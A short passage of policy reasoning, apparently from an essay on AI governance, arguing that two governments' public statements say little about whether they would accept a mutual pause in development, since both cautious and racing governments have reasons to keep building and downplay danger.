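The two governments' statements are weak evidence that they would refuse a pause in all circumstances, though. A government that would stop if it trusted its rival to stop has reason to keep building while it lacks that trust, just like one that would race regardless. Either kind might also play down the danger, since admitting fear could weaken its bargaining position. A serious offer of a mutual halt with inspections would help distinguish the two kinds, but neither government has publicly made one.
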